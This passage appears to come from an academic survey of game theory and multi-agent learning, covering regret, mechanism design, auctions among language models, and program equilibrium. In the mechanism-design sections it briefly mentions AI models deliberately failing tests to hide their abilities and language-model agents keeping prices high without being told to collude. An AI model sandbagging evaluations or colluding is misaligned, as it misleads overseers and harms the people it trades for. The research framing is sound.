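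Hart and Mas-Colell's main result is that if everyone follows a certain rule based on conditional regret, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Under this rule, a player who has just chosen j usually chooses it again, but switches to k with a probability proportional to the average conditional regret for not having replaced j with k. The players need to know their own payoffs and what everyone has done, but not one another's payoffs.

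Aumann derived correlated equilibrium from a common prior, but these players don't need one. The history they have all observed takes the place of the third party in Chicken. Their tendency to repeat an action also matters, because without it two players who start out mismatched in a coordination game could keep switching at the same time and never match.

The record may keep moving within the set instead of settling on one equilibrium, and Hart and Mas-Colell say that rules this simple can't be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. An opponent who knows the rule can also keep a player's conditional regrets positive. A second rule from Hart and Mas-Colell prevents this, but it requires solving a system of equations in every round.

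Achieving low conditional regret can also take many rounds when there are many actions. According to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), the number of rounds an early method needed was roughly proportional to the number of actions. With newer methods, it grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of actions, but that power rises steeply as the permitted regret shrinks.

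### When low regret costs money

The main objection to regret is that it treats the opponent's actions as fixed. Shoham and colleagues' game of teaching and learning, described earlier, shows the problem. Its full payoffs are below.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player 1 more than Up in either column. The regret for Down is therefore the number of rounds in which the row player chose Up, so a no-regret player must choose Down almost always. Against an attentive column player, this earns 2 a round. A row player who always chooses Up to teach the column player earns more, 3 a round, despite adding 1 to their regret each time.

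The row player can earn even more by mixing. The column player prefers Right as long as the row player chooses Up more than a third of the time, so a row player who chooses Up only slightly more often than that will earn almost 11/3, or about 3.67. Stone points out that teaching assumes the other player is learning. Against someone who always chooses Left, Up earns 1 instead of 2.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every act of cooperation adds at least 1 to the regret for Defect, so a player with low regret must defect almost always. Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, earns 3 a round against itself. Its regret is 2 a round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5.

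Comparing a player's record with a wider range of alternatives doesn't solve this. Fudenberg and Levine proposed in 1998 that a good rule should also exploit simple patterns in the opponent's play. But if the comparison holds the opponent's actions fixed, defecting is the best response to any pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A better answer is policy regret, which researchers developed in the 2000s and 2010s. It measures how much more a player would have earned from another course of action if the opponent had responded to it. Someone who always defects against Tit-for-Tat earns 5 once and then 1 a round. Always cooperating would have earned 3 a round, so the policy regret is about 2 a round, although the ordinary regret for Cooperate, which holds the opponent's moves fixed, is negative.

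Earlier versions of regret compared a player only with someone who repeats one action. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) also allow strategies that respond to the history of play and change over time. Two Tit-for-Tat players have low regret by this standard. In experiments with games such as the Stag Hunt, learning rules that minimised this regret could also lead to more cooperative play and higher payoffs.

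No rule can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. One opponent might cooperate forever if the player's first action is Cooperate and defect forever otherwise, while another does the reverse. A player who can't tell them apart may choose wrongly in the first round and can't undo the mistake later. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret requires that neither the opponent nor the comparison strategy has a perfect memory, and that the comparison strategy changes slowly.

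Their practical rules require more than this. In a two-player game, the guarantee for one rule covers only opponents whose probability of choosing any action never changes by more than a factor of 8/7, whatever has happened. That excludes Tit-for-Tat, which switches from certain cooperation to certain defection. Another rule's guarantee covers opponents who remember a fixed number of rounds, always give every action some chance and change their strategies slowly. A Tit-for-Tat player who occasionally acts at random would qualify. This seems the most useful result, since ordinary regret handles such players badly.

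### Different guarantees for different opponents

In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham proposed that a designer choose a target class of opponents and require three things of a learning rule.

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in the class, the average payoff comes within a small amount ε of what the best response would earn.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the rule earns within ε of the player's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates (that is, improves on for one player without harming another).
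- Safety: against anyone else, it earns within ε of the security level.

The rule must achieve all this with high probability and in a reasonable number of rounds. Bowling and Veloso had earlier proposed that a rule must settle on fixed probabilities. Powers and Shoham objected that this requirement restricts how an agent plays instead of what it earns, and that it rules out Tit-for-Tat.

How much the last two criteria require depends on the game. These are the figures for the games used earlier.

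| Game | Safety requires about | Compatibility requires about |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 4 |
| Chicken | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |

Compatibility is valuable in the Stag Hunt, where it requires two copies of a learning rule to learn to hunt stag together, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma two copies can satisfy it by defecting forever.

Powers and Shoham's own algorithm targets opponents who use the same probabilities in every round. It starts as a "bully", choosing the mix of actions that would earn most if the opponent responded as well as possible, like the row player who chooses Up just over a third of the time. If the opponent's behaviour looks steady, the algorithm switches to a best response. Otherwise it keeps bullying if that is working, and responds to the opponent's recent play if it isn't. Whenever its average payoff falls below the security level, it plays the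 strategy that guarantees that level. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with the cube of 1/ε, so halving ε multiplies it by eight.

In a tournament of 200,000-round matches across many kinds of game, the algorithm earned more than its rivals against every opponent except itself, where it came a close second. But it always gave way to a pure bully, which then got the better outcome in games like Chicken.

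The most important decision is which class of opponents to target. A player who targets only steady opponents need not cooperate with Tit-for-Tat. Later work, including *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, considers opponents who respond to a limited number of past rounds. Tit-for-Tat is one of these, and the best long-run response to it is to cooperate. The designer still has to know which opponents the player is likely to face.

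### The 2007 exchange

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, one of a set of replies published with Shoham and colleagues' article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that teaching is often pointless. If many people play in random pairs and see only their own games, a player is unlikely to meet today's opponent again soon, so choosing whatever is best for the current round is close to optimal. The objection to ordinary regret largely disappears in such a population, though it still applies when the same two agents meet repeatedly.

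Fudenberg and Levine also criticised the argument that Rock-Paper-Scissors champions never play the equilibrium strategy. Somebody will win a tournament however the entrants play, but equilibrium depends on whether any strategy would have done better on average against the whole field.

They added that economists study learning mainly to predict behaviour. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, offered evidence that models without foresight can predict it well. In an experiment by Danieli that they describe, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 300 rounds in groups of four. In the last 50 rounds, they cooperated 65 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 15 per cent of the time when partners changed at random after every round. Each player would still have met each of the others about 100 times, so people may stop trying to teach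 long before the population is large enough to make teaching useless.

Erev and Roth also compared a simple learning model with equilibrium in ten randomly chosen constant-sum games, which are strategically the same as zero-sum games. The learning model predicted a new pair's behaviour about as well as observing 16.7 other pairs would, while equilibrium predicted it about as well as observing 1.17 pairs. Equilibrium therefore predicted behaviour poorly in the games where the case for it as advice is strongest.

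Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, doubted that the five agendas could be kept separate, since agents often cooperate with some peers and compete with others. They also thought equilibrium was more useful to designers than Shoham and colleagues had allowed, because it can show where an evolving population will settle. They describe a study of two auction designs in which half the traders started with a strategy that imitates people and half with an automated one. All the traders ended up using the automated strategy in one design and the human-like strategy in the other.

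Stone, who thought game theory too narrow a frame for learning among agents, gave the example of simulated robot soccer. Each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. Nobody could calculate an equilibrium for this game. Regret is also hard to apply, because a player can't tell what a different pass would have led to.

### Language models as learners and teachers

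Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of GPT-4 and other language models of that period. In repeated games, the models saw what each of their actions would have earned in past rounds, but not the payoff table. They were not told to minimise regret. Their average regret usually fell over time, often faster than that of standard no-regret rules. One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player keeps regret low by defecting, so low regret is not evidence that the models played well together.

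The models did worse against an adversary. After GPT-4 had stated its probabilities for two actions, the adversary assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier one and 0 to the other. A player can keep regret low here only by staying close to even odds, and Park and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-4's average regret was falling. GPT-4 recognised a regularly alternating pattern of losses, but failed when noise was added to it. Small models that the researchers trained directly to minimise regret handled both the adversary and the noisy pattern.

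Researchers are still working on how to train models for low regret. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) examines when a model that learns to predict the next move in records of games will have low regret. Those records may include few opponents who try to exploit a predictable player. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) describes regret minimisation as unsolved for current language models, but reports that further training with regret-based signals has helped them adapt in single-agent tasks. It adds a training objective for swap regret, which it analyses only in a single-layer model. Training with this objective could lead groups of such agents to correlated equilibrium.

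Other researchers train agents to use opponent shaping, in which an agent anticipates how its actions will change what another agent learns, and steers that agent towards outcomes the first one prefers. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the first study of this with language models, found that one agent could influence another's learning just by playing the game with it, without access to its internal workings.

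Shaping works on an agent that adapts. Stone had already warned in 2007 about several teachers playing each other, giving the example of two bullies in Chicken. If each driver keeps going straight, waiting for the other to learn to swerve, both get 0 in every round, although either could have guaranteed 2 by swerving.

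## Designing the game so that the right action is clear

If the crossroads in Chicken had a traffic light, neither driver would need to teach the other anything. Suppose a driver who goes straight on red pays a fine worth more than 1. The driver facing the red light then does better by giving way, whatever the other driver does. The driver with the green light can work this out, and so can go.

A mechanism is a set of rules, designed in advance, that turns agents' actions or reports into outcomes. Unlike social laws for robots, which rely on obedience, a mechanism has to work for agents with their own aims. The safest mechanisms give every agent a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. Each agent then doesn't have to guess what the others will do or share a convention with them.

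### Second-price auctions

The economist William Vickrey described the best-known example, the second-price auction, in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 30 to one bidder. The table shows what she gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | She bids 25 | She bids 30 | She bids 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
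| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 27 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her bid determines whether she wins, but her rivals' bids set the price. Bidding below 30 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between her bid and 30, and she then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding above 30 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 30 and her bid, and she then pays more than the painting is worth to her. The same is true for any value, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy.

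In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so each bidder has to forecast what her rivals will bid. Suppose there are three bidders, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 49. It is an equilibrium for everyone to bid two-thirds of their value, so a bidder who values the item at 30 would bid 20. But if she knows that neither rival will bid above 5, she should bid just over 5.

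### The revelation principle

A designer can't examine every possible set of rules, but the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard, Roger Myerson and others developed in the 1970s, means she doesn't have to. In the first-price auction, the designer could ask bidders for their values and then bid two-thirds of each reported value on their behalf. If a bidder whose value is 30 could gain by reporting 24, she could also have gained by bidding 16 instead of 20 in the original auction, so 20 would not have been her equilibrium bid. The same construction works for any equilibrium of any mechanism. The designer therefore only has to consider mechanisms that ask agents for their private information and in which honest answers are an equilibrium. If none of these can produce an outcome, no other mechanism can produce it in equilibrium.

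The principle assumes that agents can report everything relevant and that the designer will stick to the announced rules after hearing the answers. It also assumes that agents play the intended equilibrium, although the new mechanism may have other equilibria. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if the strategies it replaces were dominant. In the two-thirds auction, a bidder should report honestly only if she expects the others to.

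*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the principle to AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer doesn't know. A capable model can pass for a weaker one by failing tests on purpose, but a weak model can't fake abilities it lacks. Because the agents act as well as report, the rules must deter an agent from lying about its aims or abilities and then ignoring the instructions it gets as a result.

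### What no mechanism can do

Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that voting has no equivalent of the second-price auction. Suppose a voting rule picks one winner, lets voters rank the candidates in any order, and has at least three candidates who could each win under some combination of votes. If honest voting is a dominant strategy for everyone, then one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those candidates always wins.

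For example, suppose the candidate with the most first choices wins. Four voters prefer A to B to C, three prefer B to A to C, and two prefer C to B to A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. The two supporters of C would do better to vote for B, who then wins with five. But whether this helps them depends on how the others vote, so they have to predict those votes. The theorem doesn't apply to auctions because bidders can pay and each cares only about their own purchase.

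Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that payments don't always help. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only what an object is worth to themselves, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. No mechanism can ensure that they trade whenever both could gain while also keeping both willing to take part and needing no outside subsidy. This holds even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium.

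A rule that makes honesty the dominant strategy for both buyer and seller shows the difficulty. The buyer pays the seller's reported value, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can affect their own price, so neither has a reason to lie. But if the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and someone else has to supply the other 20.

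### Equilibrium as a fallback, and the robust reply

Designers who can't afford the subsidy can choose a rule with dominant strategies or one that misses fewer trades but depends on the traders playing an equilibrium. Suppose each trader's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Under a fixed price of 50, each trader accepts or refuses. Under split-the-difference, the buyer names an offer and the seller names an asking price. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

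| Rule | They trade if | Share of possible gains achieved | Forecast needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 50 | Seller's value is below 50 and buyer's is above | 75% | No |
| Split the difference, in equilibrium | Buyer's value is at least 25 higher | 84% | Yes |
| Subsidised trade | Buyer's value is higher | 100% | No |

The 84 per cent comes from an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described in 1983, and no mechanism without a subsidy can do better here. In that equilibrium, a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48 and a seller with a value of 40 asks about 52, so they miss a trade that the fixed price would have allowed. The rule has other equilibria, some much worse, and traders who expect different equilibria may fail to trade even more often.

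Bergemann and Morris argued in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) that a designer rarely knows what agents believe about one another, and asked which mechanisms would work whatever those beliefs were. If each agent knows its own values and some further conditions hold, these are the mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy. In the trading example, using such a mechanism means giving up nine percentage points of the possible gains to avoid relying on the traders' forecasts. That seems worthwhile for strangers who will trade once, but not for experienced traders whose habits the designer has studied.

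The designer of a safety mechanism may not know every action an AI system could take, and robustness to unknown beliefs doesn't solve this problem. The UK AISI, a government institute that studies risks from AI, asks whether similar methods could protect against unknown actions.

### Rules that agents can see through

A dominant strategy helps only if agents recognise it. Shengwu Li therefore proposed a stricter standard in 2017, called obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that, at any point where an agent could first depart from its dominant strategy, the worst possible result of continuing with it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing.

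The sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who bids 30 for the painting could gain 0, while one who bids 35 could gain 30 if the rivals bid nothing. To see that 30 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid.

An ascending clock auction passes this test. The price rises in steps, bidders who leave can't return, and the last one remaining pays the price at which the last rival left. For a bidder who values the item at 30, leaving at a price of 20 yields 0, while staying with a plan to leave at 30 yields at least 0. Above 30, leaving still yields 0, and staying can't yield more.

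*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares published results on people with new auctions among language models. In one experiment with people, by John Kagel and Dan Levin, 67 per cent of bids in a second-price auction were above the bidder's value, and only 27 per cent were equal to it. People made smaller errors in clock auctions, where the price rises until bidders drop out. When bidders' values tended to be high or low together, the average error was about 9.3 per cent of the average value with sealed bids, 5.8 per cent with a clock that hid when rivals dropped out, and 3.5 per cent with one that showed it. These figures are approximate, because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from summary statistics.

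Most of the language models that made errors bid too low instead. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in auctions with three bidders and values up to 49 dollars. The table shows the average difference between bid and value, in dollars.

| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
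| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The models most often planned to bid a little below their value to leave room for profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays her own bid. GPT-4o bid between 82 and 88 per cent of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Briefly explaining that a bid affects whether you win but not what you pay cut the four models' average absolute error from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompting them to predict their rivals' behaviour, which is unnecessary in this auction, raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

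Newer models rarely need the help. Across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error was 3 cents. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.70 dollars. In many cases it had correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, but the rules did not describe a first-price auction. The rewording did not affect the two GPT-5 models. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with the clock, GPT-5 mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it made no usable bids.

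Simple explanations also help in mechanisms without money. In deferred acceptance, a method of assigning school places, students apply to schools in order of preference, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students because a rejection doesn't hurt their chances at the next school. The four older models put 4.2 per cent of pairs of schools in the wrong order, but only 0.2 per cent after reading that a rejection just sends the application to the next school. Obviously strategy-proof versions of deferred acceptance exist only for some systems of school priorities, so for the others a clear explanation may be the best a designer can offer.

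### Mediators and contracts

A designer who can't change the rules of a game may still be able to add an option to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators, which choose actions for the players who authorise them and have no power over anyone else. The third party in Chicken, by contrast, only gives instructions. The action a mediator chooses for one player can depend on which other players have authorised it.

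Suppose a mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma announces that it will cooperate for both players if both authorise it. If only one does, it will defect for that player.

| | Authorise | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, authorising the mediator does at least as well as defecting and better than cooperating directly. It does better than defecting if the other player also authorises the mediator. Authorising is therefore a dominant strategy, and two players who both do it get 3 each. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to authorise the mediator, but a player also has no reason not to authorise it. A similar mediator in the Stag Hunt would hunt stag only if both hunters consented and hare otherwise.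 A hunter who consents gets at least 2, and gets 4 if the other consents too.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also showed that mediators can make some outcomes stable against groups of players changing strategy together, even in games where no outcome would be stable in this way without a mediator.

Contracts leave the players in control of their actions but change the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are amounts of money, and both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 3.

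| With the contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, signing is also safe, because if the other player refuses, both simply play the original game.

Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Get It in Writing* (2023). Before playing, one agent could propose a binding set of payments, and the others could accept or refuse. They proved that if the agents can observe everything relevant and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff. But someone has to verify who defected and enforce the payments, and the agents need a currency that they all value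 in the same way.

### Markets and negotiations among AI agents

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin brought mechanism design to software agents in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They imagined companies that build agents separately but agree beforehand on how the agents will negotiate. For example, two delivery agents might exchange letters before setting out so that both travel less. An agent might hide a letter, or invent one, to get a better deal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin looked for rules that would produce efficient agreements and give no agent a reason to depart from a simple strategy. They found that the structure of the tasks and the kinds of deal the rules allowed determined which lies could benefit an agent.

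Proposals for markets among AI agents take this further. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents that trade with one another to become a large part of the economy, whether or not anyone plans it. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could use to bid for computing power, access to data or priority in a queue. If two assistants wanted the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for currency to spend on something its user cared about more. Their standard of fairness, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own once the auction is over.

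Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets may not produce equal results, because more capable agents may bid more cleverly. They cite early evidence that stronger assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Dominant-strategy auctions would reduce this advantage, since the best bid requires no cleverness. But Vickrey's argument for this covers a single purchase by a bidder who can put a fixed value on money, and a fixed budget weakens the guarantee. An agent can't spend the same currency twice, so its best bid now depends on later prices and therefore on the other agents' plans.

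Researchers have already built small markets of this kind. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes one with no central controller, in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to carry out the next step of a task and earn money if their work helps.

Other mechanisms use one agent's answer to check another's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) rewards a model's answer by how well it helps an expert model predict another model's answer. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) weights answers in training by how informative they are about a group's final answer.

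Bergemann and colleagues analyse an example with two agents, each of whom has a private type, H or L. An agent of type H believes there is a 2/3 probability that the other is also H, while an agent of type L is certain that the other is H. The designer scores each agent's report by how well the beliefs of the reported type predict the other agent's report.

| Own report | Other reports H | Other reports L |
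|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent of type H scores 5/9 on average by reporting H and 1/3 by reporting L, so it does best to be honest, as does an agent of type L. But if the other agent always reports H, reporting H scores 7/9 and reporting L scores 1, so an agent of type H does better by lying. Honesty is therefore only an equilibrium here, and the designer has to know what each type believes to write the table.

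### False names, collusion and the choice of rules

The argument for dominant strategies assumes that the designer knows who the agents are. A bidder can sometimes gain by placing a second bid under a false name when several objects are for sale, though not in a second-price auction for one object. A standard extension of Vickrey's auction to several objects allocates them to maximize their total value to the bidders, and charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the value the others receive. Suppose Ann values a pair of objects at 10 and Bob values the pair at 8, and neither wants just one. If both bid honestly, Ann wins and pays 8.

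Suppose Bob enters as two people, each bidding 10 for a different object. The two bids total 20, so they beat Ann's 10. If either invented bidder were removed, the remaining bidders could receive at most 10 in total, which is what they receive now. Each invented bidder therefore pays nothing, and Bob gets both objects for free. In the early 2000s, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved that no auction of this general kind can be both fully efficient and immune to such bids.

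This is a serious problem for software agents, which are easy to copy. In a market with equal budgets, a user who registers ten times gets ten budgets. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that markets may need credentials, registration and monitoring. Copies also undermine schemes that check one model's answer against another's, because they are likely to share the same mistakes.

Credentials are less effective against collusion, since the colluding agents may all be who they say they are. When an agent has a dominant strategy, it can't gain by deviating alone, but agents can still gain by deviating together. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value a painting at 30 and 28. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 28. If the second agrees to bid 0 in return for a share of the savings, the first still bids 30 and pays the seller nothing. The second can't profit by breaking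 the agreement, because outbidding the first would mean paying 30. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would have to bid low to benefit, and the second could then outbid him cheaply. The second-price auction therefore makes collusion easier to sustain, even though it also makes honest bidding easier. Researchers have seen language-model agents keep prices high without being told to collude.

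The auctioneer may also cheat. If the two highest sealed bids are 30 and 20, a seller who alone sees them can invent a bid of 29 and charge the winner 29. A bidder who suspects this should bid less than her true value, which brings back the forecasting the auction was meant to avoid. Mohammad Akbarpour and Li showed in 2020 that an ascending auction with a suitable minimum price can remove the seller's incentive to cheat in this way. Bergemann and colleagues also assume in most of their results that the designer commits to the rules. They note that a designer might revise the rules after seeing how agents behave, and that an agent that expects this may act differently from the start.

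Even an honest designer needs the authority to impose the rules. A company that owns a marketplace has that authority there, but it may aim for profit instead of the users' benefit. Nobody has that authority over AI agents in general. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how far a market for AI agents is insulated from the human economy, which depends on many separate decisions. A company that puts strict limits on its own agents may lose business to one that doesn't, so the companies can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma themselves.

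## Agents that can read, simulate or resemble each other

The argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma holds the other player's action fixed. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Critics think this comparison goes wrong when the players are copies of each other, because they will probably act alike. They also think it goes wrong when each player can inspect the other before acting, because one player's choice of strategy can then change what the other does. Both situations are more likely for software than for people.

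### Playing against a copy

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. J. V. Howard later compared them to two good students working on the same sum, who will reach the same answer. On this view, equally rational players in the same situation will make the same decision. Each gets 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, so both should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality and thought that knowing the other player to be of similar ability was enough to justify it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe Hofstadter's claim about similar ability as controversial, to say the least.

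The players don't have to be perfect copies. Suppose that, whichever action a player takes, the other takes the same one with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p on average, and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), which is 5 − 4p. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The argument for cooperating needs the other player's action to vary with one's own, and frequent matching isn't enough. Two strangers who each defect 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, will choose the same action 82 per cent of the time. But a stranger who cooperates will still meet a defector nine times in ten and earn 0.3 on average, while one who defects will earn 1.4.

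Under causal decision theory, the argument fails even for perfect copies, because actions are judged by what they cause and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q, which is higher for every q. On this view, a player who cooperates gets good evidence that the copy has cooperated too, but gives up the chance to earn 5 by defecting.

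Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the player would be most pleased to learn she had taken. Cooperating is good news because it means her copy probably cooperated too. Evidential theorists object that the causal calculation uses the same q for both actions, although the player knows that q is high if she cooperates and low if she defects. They add that two copies who reason causally can predict that they will get 1 each, while two who reason evidentially will get 3 each.

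The causal theorist is right that neither choice affects the other, but the evidential theorist correctly predicts who ends up with more. Their disagreement matters less to a designer who writes one program for both players. That designer determines both actions, so even a causal theorist would advise making the program cooperate. When two designers work separately, neither determines both actions.

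The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s, on more practical grounds, that a player has to be able to deal with opponents who reason differently. A player who can't is like a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that she would have won if her opponents had played correctly. Superrationality gives no advice about such opponents, so a player needs evidence that the other is similar before relying on it.

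### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that could learn this from experience. A standard reinforcement learner treats its own behaviour as separate from the world it predicts. Their embedded agents instead assign probabilities to whole universes that include the agent itself, and predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's own action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

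Two agents may be similar because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they separately found the same solution to a task. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that considers simpler universes more probable will expect some similarity from the start, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, just as two similar files compress well together.

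They propose two solution concepts for such agents, based partly on Spohn's later work on equilibria in which players' actions depend on one another. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are related to the others'. For example, an agent that believes its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9 expects a payoff of 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so two such agents can both cooperate in equilibrium. An embedded equilibrium replaces these beliefs with the true similarities between the agents.

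Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each gives some probability to the universe it is actually in. Their most general agents meet this condition with the help of reflective oracles, an idealised mathematical device. The result doesn't extend to the embedded equilibrium. This matters because an agent that always defects gets no evidence about what its copy would do if the agent itself cooperated, so two identical agents that wrongly believe they are unrelated could keep defecting.

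### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among programs, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Causal decision theorists have no objection to this, because submitting a different program can cause the other program to act differently.

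The simplest cooperative example is a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This comparison is possible because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own code. If one player submits CliqueBot, the other gets 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting any other program, because CliqueBot then defects. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium. Howard and the economist Preston McAfee had both described such a program in the 1980s. Tennenholtz used the same kind of comparison to prove a version of the folk theorem for games played only once.

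This equilibrium is stable but fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line, the two programs are no longer identical and both defect. Two teams that want to cooperate but write their versions of CliqueBot separately will almost certainly get 1 each. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know about them in advance.

### Cooperating because of a proof

A more flexible program would look at what the other program does instead of how its code is written. It could run the other program and copy the result. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes.

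Barasz and colleagues avoid this with mathematical proofs. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call a version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

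Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection seems as consistent with that rule as mutual cooperation. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. For any statement P, if a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

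This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds too obvious to imply anything. But a proof system can't generally prove that its own proofs are reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when P is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

The argument for two FairBots goes as follows.

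1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true. For the same reason, if B is provable, A is true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part. So if "A and B" is provable, A and B are both true. The proof system can establish this from the two programs' code.
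4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Step 4 isn't circular, because the proof of Löb's theorem doesn't start by assuming P. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove both that S is provable and that P follows from this, so it can prove P. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. The system has now shown that if S is provable, P is true, which is equivalent to S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

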